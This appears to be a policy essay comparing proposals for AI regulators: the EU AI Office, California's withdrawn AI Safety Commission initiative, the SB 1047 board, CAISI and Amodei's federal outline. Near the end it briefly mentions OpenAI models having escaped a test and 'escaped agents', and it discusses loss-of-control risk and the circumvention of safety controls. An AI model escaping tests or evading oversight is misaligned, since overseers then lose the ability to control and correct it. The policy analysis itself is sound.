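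Gardhouse and colleagues also object that regulators learn most about a product before it goes on sale, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that people give it afterwards. They want authorities to watch agents continuously, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already provide. They wrote before the AI Office had used its powers, so their argument rests on the text of the law and the staffing figures rather than on any failed case. The argument is persuasive on reporting, because a company that can't tell what caused the harm may never become obliged to report it.

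### Specialists who depend on each other

The law already provides for some of the pooling. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, of every serious incident with a high-risk system. If one model update made a triage tool in Poland and a lending assistant in Spain too ready to agree with users, the AI Office could receive both reports, notice the shared model and question its developer. American sector regulators have no equivalent. But someone at the AI Office has to check the reports for a shared model, and the reports have to identify the model each system uses.

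The steps that involve rights bodies look weakest, because they have the loosest deadlines. A provider has 15 days to report discrimination, and a market surveillance authority has seven days to act. The Act sets no number of days for telling the equality body, sending it documents or running the test it requests. A busy authority will naturally do the work with a deadline first. The Commission could recommend time limits in its guidance on Article 73, which it published in draft in September 2025, though only legislators could make them binding.

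Requests to the AI Office can also take a long time. If OpenAI's own résumé screener discriminated against applicants in Spain, the Spanish authority could not investigate it alone. That authority could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have four months to say whether it intended to. OpenAI would also send its incident report to the AI Office, which would have to pass the information to the country where OpenAI or its representative is based. That country might not be Spain.

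Smaller countries can get help with the technical work. The Commission must designate testing centres that give national authorities independent advice, and authorities can investigate jointly when a product poses a serious risk in several countries. An authority in Malta could deal with a discriminatory hiring tool without its own machine-learning laboratory, but it would need at least one person who could recognize a suspicious report, ask a testing centre for the right test, and explain the result to the equality body.

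## Proposals for a dedicated AI regulator

No American agency has the powers over model developers that the EU's AI Office has. One of the most detailed plans for such an agency came from Alexander Oldham, a Californian who had never run a political campaign and used chatbots to help with the legal drafting. His initiative, 25-0034A1, would have asked the state's voters to create a California AI Safety Commission. Other proposals are less complete, but some have much more powerful supporters, including the head of Anthropic.

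### The California AI Safety Commission

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, which Oldham (2026) submitted, would have given the commission seven members. The governor would choose three, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker one each. Members would serve six-year terms and could be removed only for a cause such as neglect or bias towards the industry. Anyone who had held a senior job at a frontier AI company in the previous three years could not serve, and former members could not work for one for five years.

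The commission would oversee a company only if it met all of these conditions:

- It does its main frontier AI research in California, or has at least 100 people there working on frontier AI.
- It meets at least two of six measures of size, such as a valuation above $10 billion or annual AI revenue above $500 million.
- It controls a model above a capability threshold that the commission would set.

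Until the commission set that threshold, a model would qualify if its training used more than 10^26 operations, if it could pass three of five professional licensing exams, or if it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. These tests would cover a well-funded company with no revenue, which is not subject to the heaviest duties in SB 53. But a developer could avoid the commission by moving its research to Texas and keeping fewer than 100 frontier staff in California, even if millions of Californians used its chatbot.

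Each company would need a plan to deal with job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would certify companies whose plans matched the best practices that at least one developer had shown to be feasible. A certified company could expand its models' capabilities after giving 14 days' notice.

Suppose an uncertified developer gives notice on March 1 that it wants to train a much larger model. The commission has until April 15 to object. It can delay the training for up to 180 days, until October 12, if it finds that the developer's plan is materially inadequate, the weakness creates a material risk, a certified rival has done better, and the delay is necessary to stop the developer from getting ahead of certified competitors. The developer can end the delay early by fixing its plan. If the commission misses the April deadline,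 the developer can start training.

A serious drawback of judging companies against each other is that the commission could not delay the whole industry, or any company over a weakness that every company shared. If no developer had a secure sandbox, none would have to wait. The commission could then only issue an emergency order, which would require substantial evidence of catastrophic danger, an imminent loss of human control or active circumvention of required safety controls. The order would last 14 days, and the commission could extend it by up to 60 days after a hearing.

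The commission could also write rules, subpoena evidence, audit companies and impose fines itself. The largest fine would be 20% of a company's California revenue during the violation, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company earning $2 billion a year in the state that ignored a delay order for three months could owe up to $100 million.

### Cost and withdrawal

Companies would fund the commission through a registration fee of up to $5 million and an annual charge of up to 0.5% of California revenue, capped at $20 million. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the measure would probably cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would generally cover. It also warned that tax revenue could change if companies altered their research or investment in California.

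Six companies paying the top registration fee would have raised $30 million in the first year, far more than the roughly $2.8 million a year that the governor's budget proposed for SB 53 across Cal OES and the Department of Justice. The commission could probably have afforded a serious technical staff, and the text let it pay AI specialists more than standard state salaries.

Oldham needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that the average California initiative campaign in 2024 spent $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, his initiative would have cost about $8.2 million. He had no such campaign and later said he had only wanted to raise awareness.

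OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked California's campaign finance watchdog to investigate his connections to the AI industry. Oldham said the family link was a coincidence, and Anthropic said it had no part in the measure and opposed it. He withdrew the measure, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Hackeling (2026), the state's initiative coordinator, notified county officials of the withdrawal on February 26 in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*. The withdrawal came only three weeks after the state cleared the measure for signatures, so it is not evidence of what voters think of an AI regulator.

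### The board in SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a weaker body. Its first versions set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency, and developers would have sent the division their safety protocols. Committee amendments placed the division under a new Board of Frontier Models, according to a 2024 California Assembly analysis. Legislators later removed the division and kept the board.

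The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the board nine members, including experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as well as people from the AI industry and the open-source community. Each year, GovOps would have written the computing thresholds for covered models, binding rules for auditors, and guidance on preventing catastrophic harm, and the board's main job would have been to approve or reject them.

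| | AI Safety Commission (2026 initiative) | Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven, removable only for cause | Nine, removable at will by whoever appointed them |
| Rules | Writes its own | Approves rules that GovOps writes |
| Investigations and fines | Subpoenas, audits and fines | None; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Stopping a model | Delay orders and emergency orders | None; the attorney general can ask a court |

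In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to eliminate the original division, arguing that the new agency would have a broad and vague mandate, no first-hand experience of building frontier models, and wide freedom to follow its own political agenda. Anthropic wanted the state to enforce honesty about safety plans and to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened. It also asked legislators to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, the deadline SB 53 later adopted.

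The legislative record doesn't explicitly explain why SB 53 left out the board. In his veto message, Newsom objected more generally to regulation without an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Most likely, the board had little left to do. The July 2025 version of SB 53 set no particular standards for companies' safety plans, as the California Assembly noted, so nobody had to write or approve them. It had the attorney general update the thresholds, and legislators later dropped the audits too. In November 2026, state officials proposed bringing back minimum standards and outside testing, which would give such a board substantial work.

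### CAISI and Congress

The closest federal equivalent to a dedicated AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. CAISI tests models for national security risks and works with developers by agreement. It has no authority of its own to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

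Its work apparently still depends on cooperation. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said President Trump's AI executive order should go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He was still asking for mandatory testing in November.

OpenAI's June 2026 policy framework calls for strengthening CAISI and making it the government's "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) responded that the framework's obligations have to be met in order, and that it leaves out what must be in place before each one. For instance, CAISI could not fairly delay a release before it had a reliable test and enough staff to run it. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since it might prefer one federal evaluator to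 the states that are suing it.

At least one bill in Congress names a lead agency. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put a mandatory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part. The department's national laboratories have powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets, which would help it evaluate weapons risks but not deal with chatbots that harm teenagers. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

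Democrats take control of both houses that month, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Supporters would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

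### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law on frontier AI:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
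- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element includes the strongest power, which would let the government block a model's release, or stop its training and internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but his outline doesn't say which agency should make the decisions. In an earlier essay, he suggested modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

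This is a large change from Anthropic's position in July 2024. But in a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) had already written that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Amodei gave a somewhat different reason in 2026, that the risks had clearly arrived.

Anthropic's commercial position has also changed. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), by September 2026 the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A limit on the industry's pace would most benefit the leading company, because rivals would find it harder to catch up.

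Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it regulates, but here Sacks presumably suspects that Anthropic wants to shape the rules from the start. People who favour regulation have similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that Trump is wrong to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the solution.

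The charge oversimplifies Anthropic's interests. The speed limit would help the leading company, but a power to block dangerous models would probably affect the most capable ones first, and those may well be Anthropic's. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its models are dangerous. Sacks and Amodei disagree about that danger too. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that Sacks said in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

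Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own, delaying training of its next model from November to January. Amodei answers that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that refuses to take part can put the public at risk. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also risk breaking competition law, and several already face a lawsuit alleging that they did. A legal requirement could largely remove that problem.

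### What a new body would do better

The best argument for a dedicated AI regulator is that very few people can test a frontier model well. If ten agencies each hired two of them, none would have a team able to check a developer's work. A single agency with all 20 could run its own tests and notice when the same fault appeared in several companies' models.

A government can bring experts together without making them regulators, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. The EU AI Office's trouble with hiring suggests that pay matters more for attracting experts than the power to issue fines.

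Supporters also want developers to have one point of contact. After a dangerous incident, a company could send one full report to people who understand it, instead of preparing versions for three states. This works only if other agencies stop asking for their own reports. If the state laws stayed in force, a federal regulator would be one more agency to report to. Congress could make it the only one by preempting those laws, but that would be a serious drawback if the new regulator turned out to be weak, since the states could no longer act in its place.

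A dedicated regulator could also avoid the neglect that Biber predicts in agencies with several goals, if it had a single mission. Oldham's commission would have dealt with unemployment, biological weapons and election manipulation, which have little in common and need different experts. Amodei's proposal is better in this respect because it concentrates on severe risks from a few developers.

### What could go wrong

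A new regulator takes time to build. If voters had approved Oldham's measure in November 2026, the commission would have had until early May 2027 to start work, and then until the end of September to define which models it covered. AI could change a lot in those months. Even the temporary rules were partly out of date when Oldham submitted them. They would have required notice of an expansion when a model improved by 20% on any of four named tests, but the best models already scored above 90% on those tests, so they could not improve by that much.

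Supporters can reply that an existing agency also needs months to hire specialists and write rules. Oldham's measure at least set temporary thresholds based on computing power and let the attorney general seek emergency relief until the commission opened. Because a new regulator would take time to set up, it should start with borrowed staff and a narrow task, but the delay is a weak reason not to create one.

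Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because the regulator would oversee perhaps half a dozen companies that would fund it, employ most of the people it wanted to hire and know more than it did about their own models. Under Oldham's plan, the companies would also have set the certification standard, since the plan defined best practice as whatever one of them had already done. The leading company could get the commission to delay a rival by adopting an expensive safeguard that the rival lacked.

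The FAA is a warning for proposals to create a dedicated AI regulator. It had decades of expertise but still let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Oldham's text had reasonable protections against capture, including the limits on moving between the commission and industry and a right for residents and public-interest groups to sue over violations. Existing agencies are also vulnerable to capture. An emergency office with two people working on AI has little choice but to believe much of what developers tell it. A large, well-paid staff would be better able to challenge those claims.

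A federal regulator would also face political pressure. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could press it to approve a friendly company's model or block a critic's, and an order to stop a training run could cost a company a lot of money before a court ruled on it. The clear process Amodei calls for would help, especially with fast judicial review, but it would not make the agency independent. A state commission could still have members whom the governor cannot dismiss at will.

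The argument that a dedicated AI regulator would duplicate existing agencies' work is strong for AI products that a sector regulator such as the FDA already reviews, but weak for frontier research. An agency that carried out advance inspections of tests like the one OpenAI's models escaped from would duplicate very little.

A new regulator is most likely to fall short on everyday harms. Discrimination was not one of Oldham's five categories, and the size and capability conditions would have excluded the makers of most hiring software. Amodei's outline also leaves out hiring, lending and false advertising. Legislators who had just created an AI regulator might well think they had dealt with AI and give nothing more to the civil rights agency. Supporters could answer that fees from developers would fund the new body, so it need not take money from other agencies. It could also let an attorney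 general move some lawyers from work on escaped agents to consumer cases.

### Replacing other agencies or helping them

Each of these proposals would have added a specialist regulator for a small group of developers without replacing the existing agencies. SB 1047 expressly left other legal duties and remedies in place, and Oldham's measure told the commission to cooperate with federal regulators. A civil rights agency investigating a hiring tool would have gained nothing directly, because neither California proposal required the new body to help other state agencies.

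A public AI laboratory could give existing agencies valuable help with testing. Suppose California's Civil Rights Department has four years of scores from a hiring tool and suspects that the tool marks down older applicants. The laboratory could run the tool on pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of age, such as the year of a degree, and measure how the scores change. The department's lawyers would then decide whether the difference broke the law. The same laboratory could check a robotaxi update for the DMV or a chatbot's safeguards for the attorney general.

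CAISI's staff could probably do some of this work without any new power over companies, since the agency asking for help would already have obtained the software. They would need a budget for it, permission to handle confidential evidence, and deadlines, because staff busy with frontier models could leave a hiring case waiting for a year. But technical advice cannot give an agency the power to block a training run.

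One laboratory might struggle both to test unreleased models and to help with enforcement cases. Developers voluntarily let CAISI test their unreleased models, and might stop if its staff later testified against them. A law that made access compulsory would solve most of this problem. Without one, it would be safer to give the two jobs to separate teams, even though that would divide a small group of experts.
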